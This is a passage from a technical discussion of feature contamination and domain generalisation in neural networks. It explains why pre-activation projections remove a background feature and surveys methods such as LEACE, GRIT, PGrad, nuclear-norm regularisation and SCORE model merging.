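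In the nullspace failure, the network does not respond to something in the test data, whereas in feature contamination it responds to something it should ignore. A projection could still help with contamination if it is applied before the activation function. At that point, the contaminated pair of neurons has the values c + b and b − c, and projecting these onto the direction (1, −1) gives c and −c. The network then outputs ReLU(c) − ReLU(−c) = c for every b, so b no longer affects the output. Applying the same projection after the activation function does not change the output, which is still zero when both neurons are inactive.

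Training accuracy is not enough to find the right direction. With c = ±0.6 and b between 0 and 1, the value c + b is at least 0.6 for positive examples and at most 0.4 for negative ones. The first neuron alone therefore separates the classes perfectly, although it mixes core and background. Many other directions also separate the classes perfectly, and together they span the whole plane, so keeping all of them would remove nothing.

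Correlation with the label does better in this example, because least squares on the two values before activation gives weights proportional to 1 and −1. But correlation would also keep spurious features, and in the XOR task it would keep only the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem to find the subspace without being told which features are core and which are background.

Existing methods use extra information instead. LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, uses labels for an unwanted concept to find a linear map that removes the concept from a representation while changing the representation as little as possible. *GRIT* (2025) uses invariant pairs, which are inputs that should receive the same prediction even though they differ in some nuisance, such as the background. If the representation is a sum of a class part and a background part, as in the linearisation conjecture,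 the difference between a pair's representations is a pure background direction. In practice the pairs are few and noisy, so the differences may also contain some of the core features.

*PGrad* (Wang, Grigsby and Qi, 2023) compares training domains. It follows a short stretch of training across all of them and builds each update from the principal directions of that path, in order to ignore noise specific to one domain. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) proposes a method that needs no domain labels. It penalises the sum of the feature matrix's singular values, which favours features that occupy few dimensions. For one data distribution, the paper shows that ordinary training with weight decay can do worse than random guessing on OOD data even with unlimited ID data, whereas limiting the rank guarantees 100% accuracy. However, low-rank features can still include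 the background, because the single direction c + b has rank 1.

*Bridging Domains through Subspace Aware Model Merging* (Chaves, 2026) applies the idea to the weights of several models, each fine-tuned on a different domain. When such models are merged, their subspaces conflict more than those of models trained for different tasks. The paper's method, SCORE, reduces these conflicts by finding a shared orthogonal basis. It requires a separate model for each domain, and it would not address a background direction that all the models had learned, because that direction would cause no conflict.
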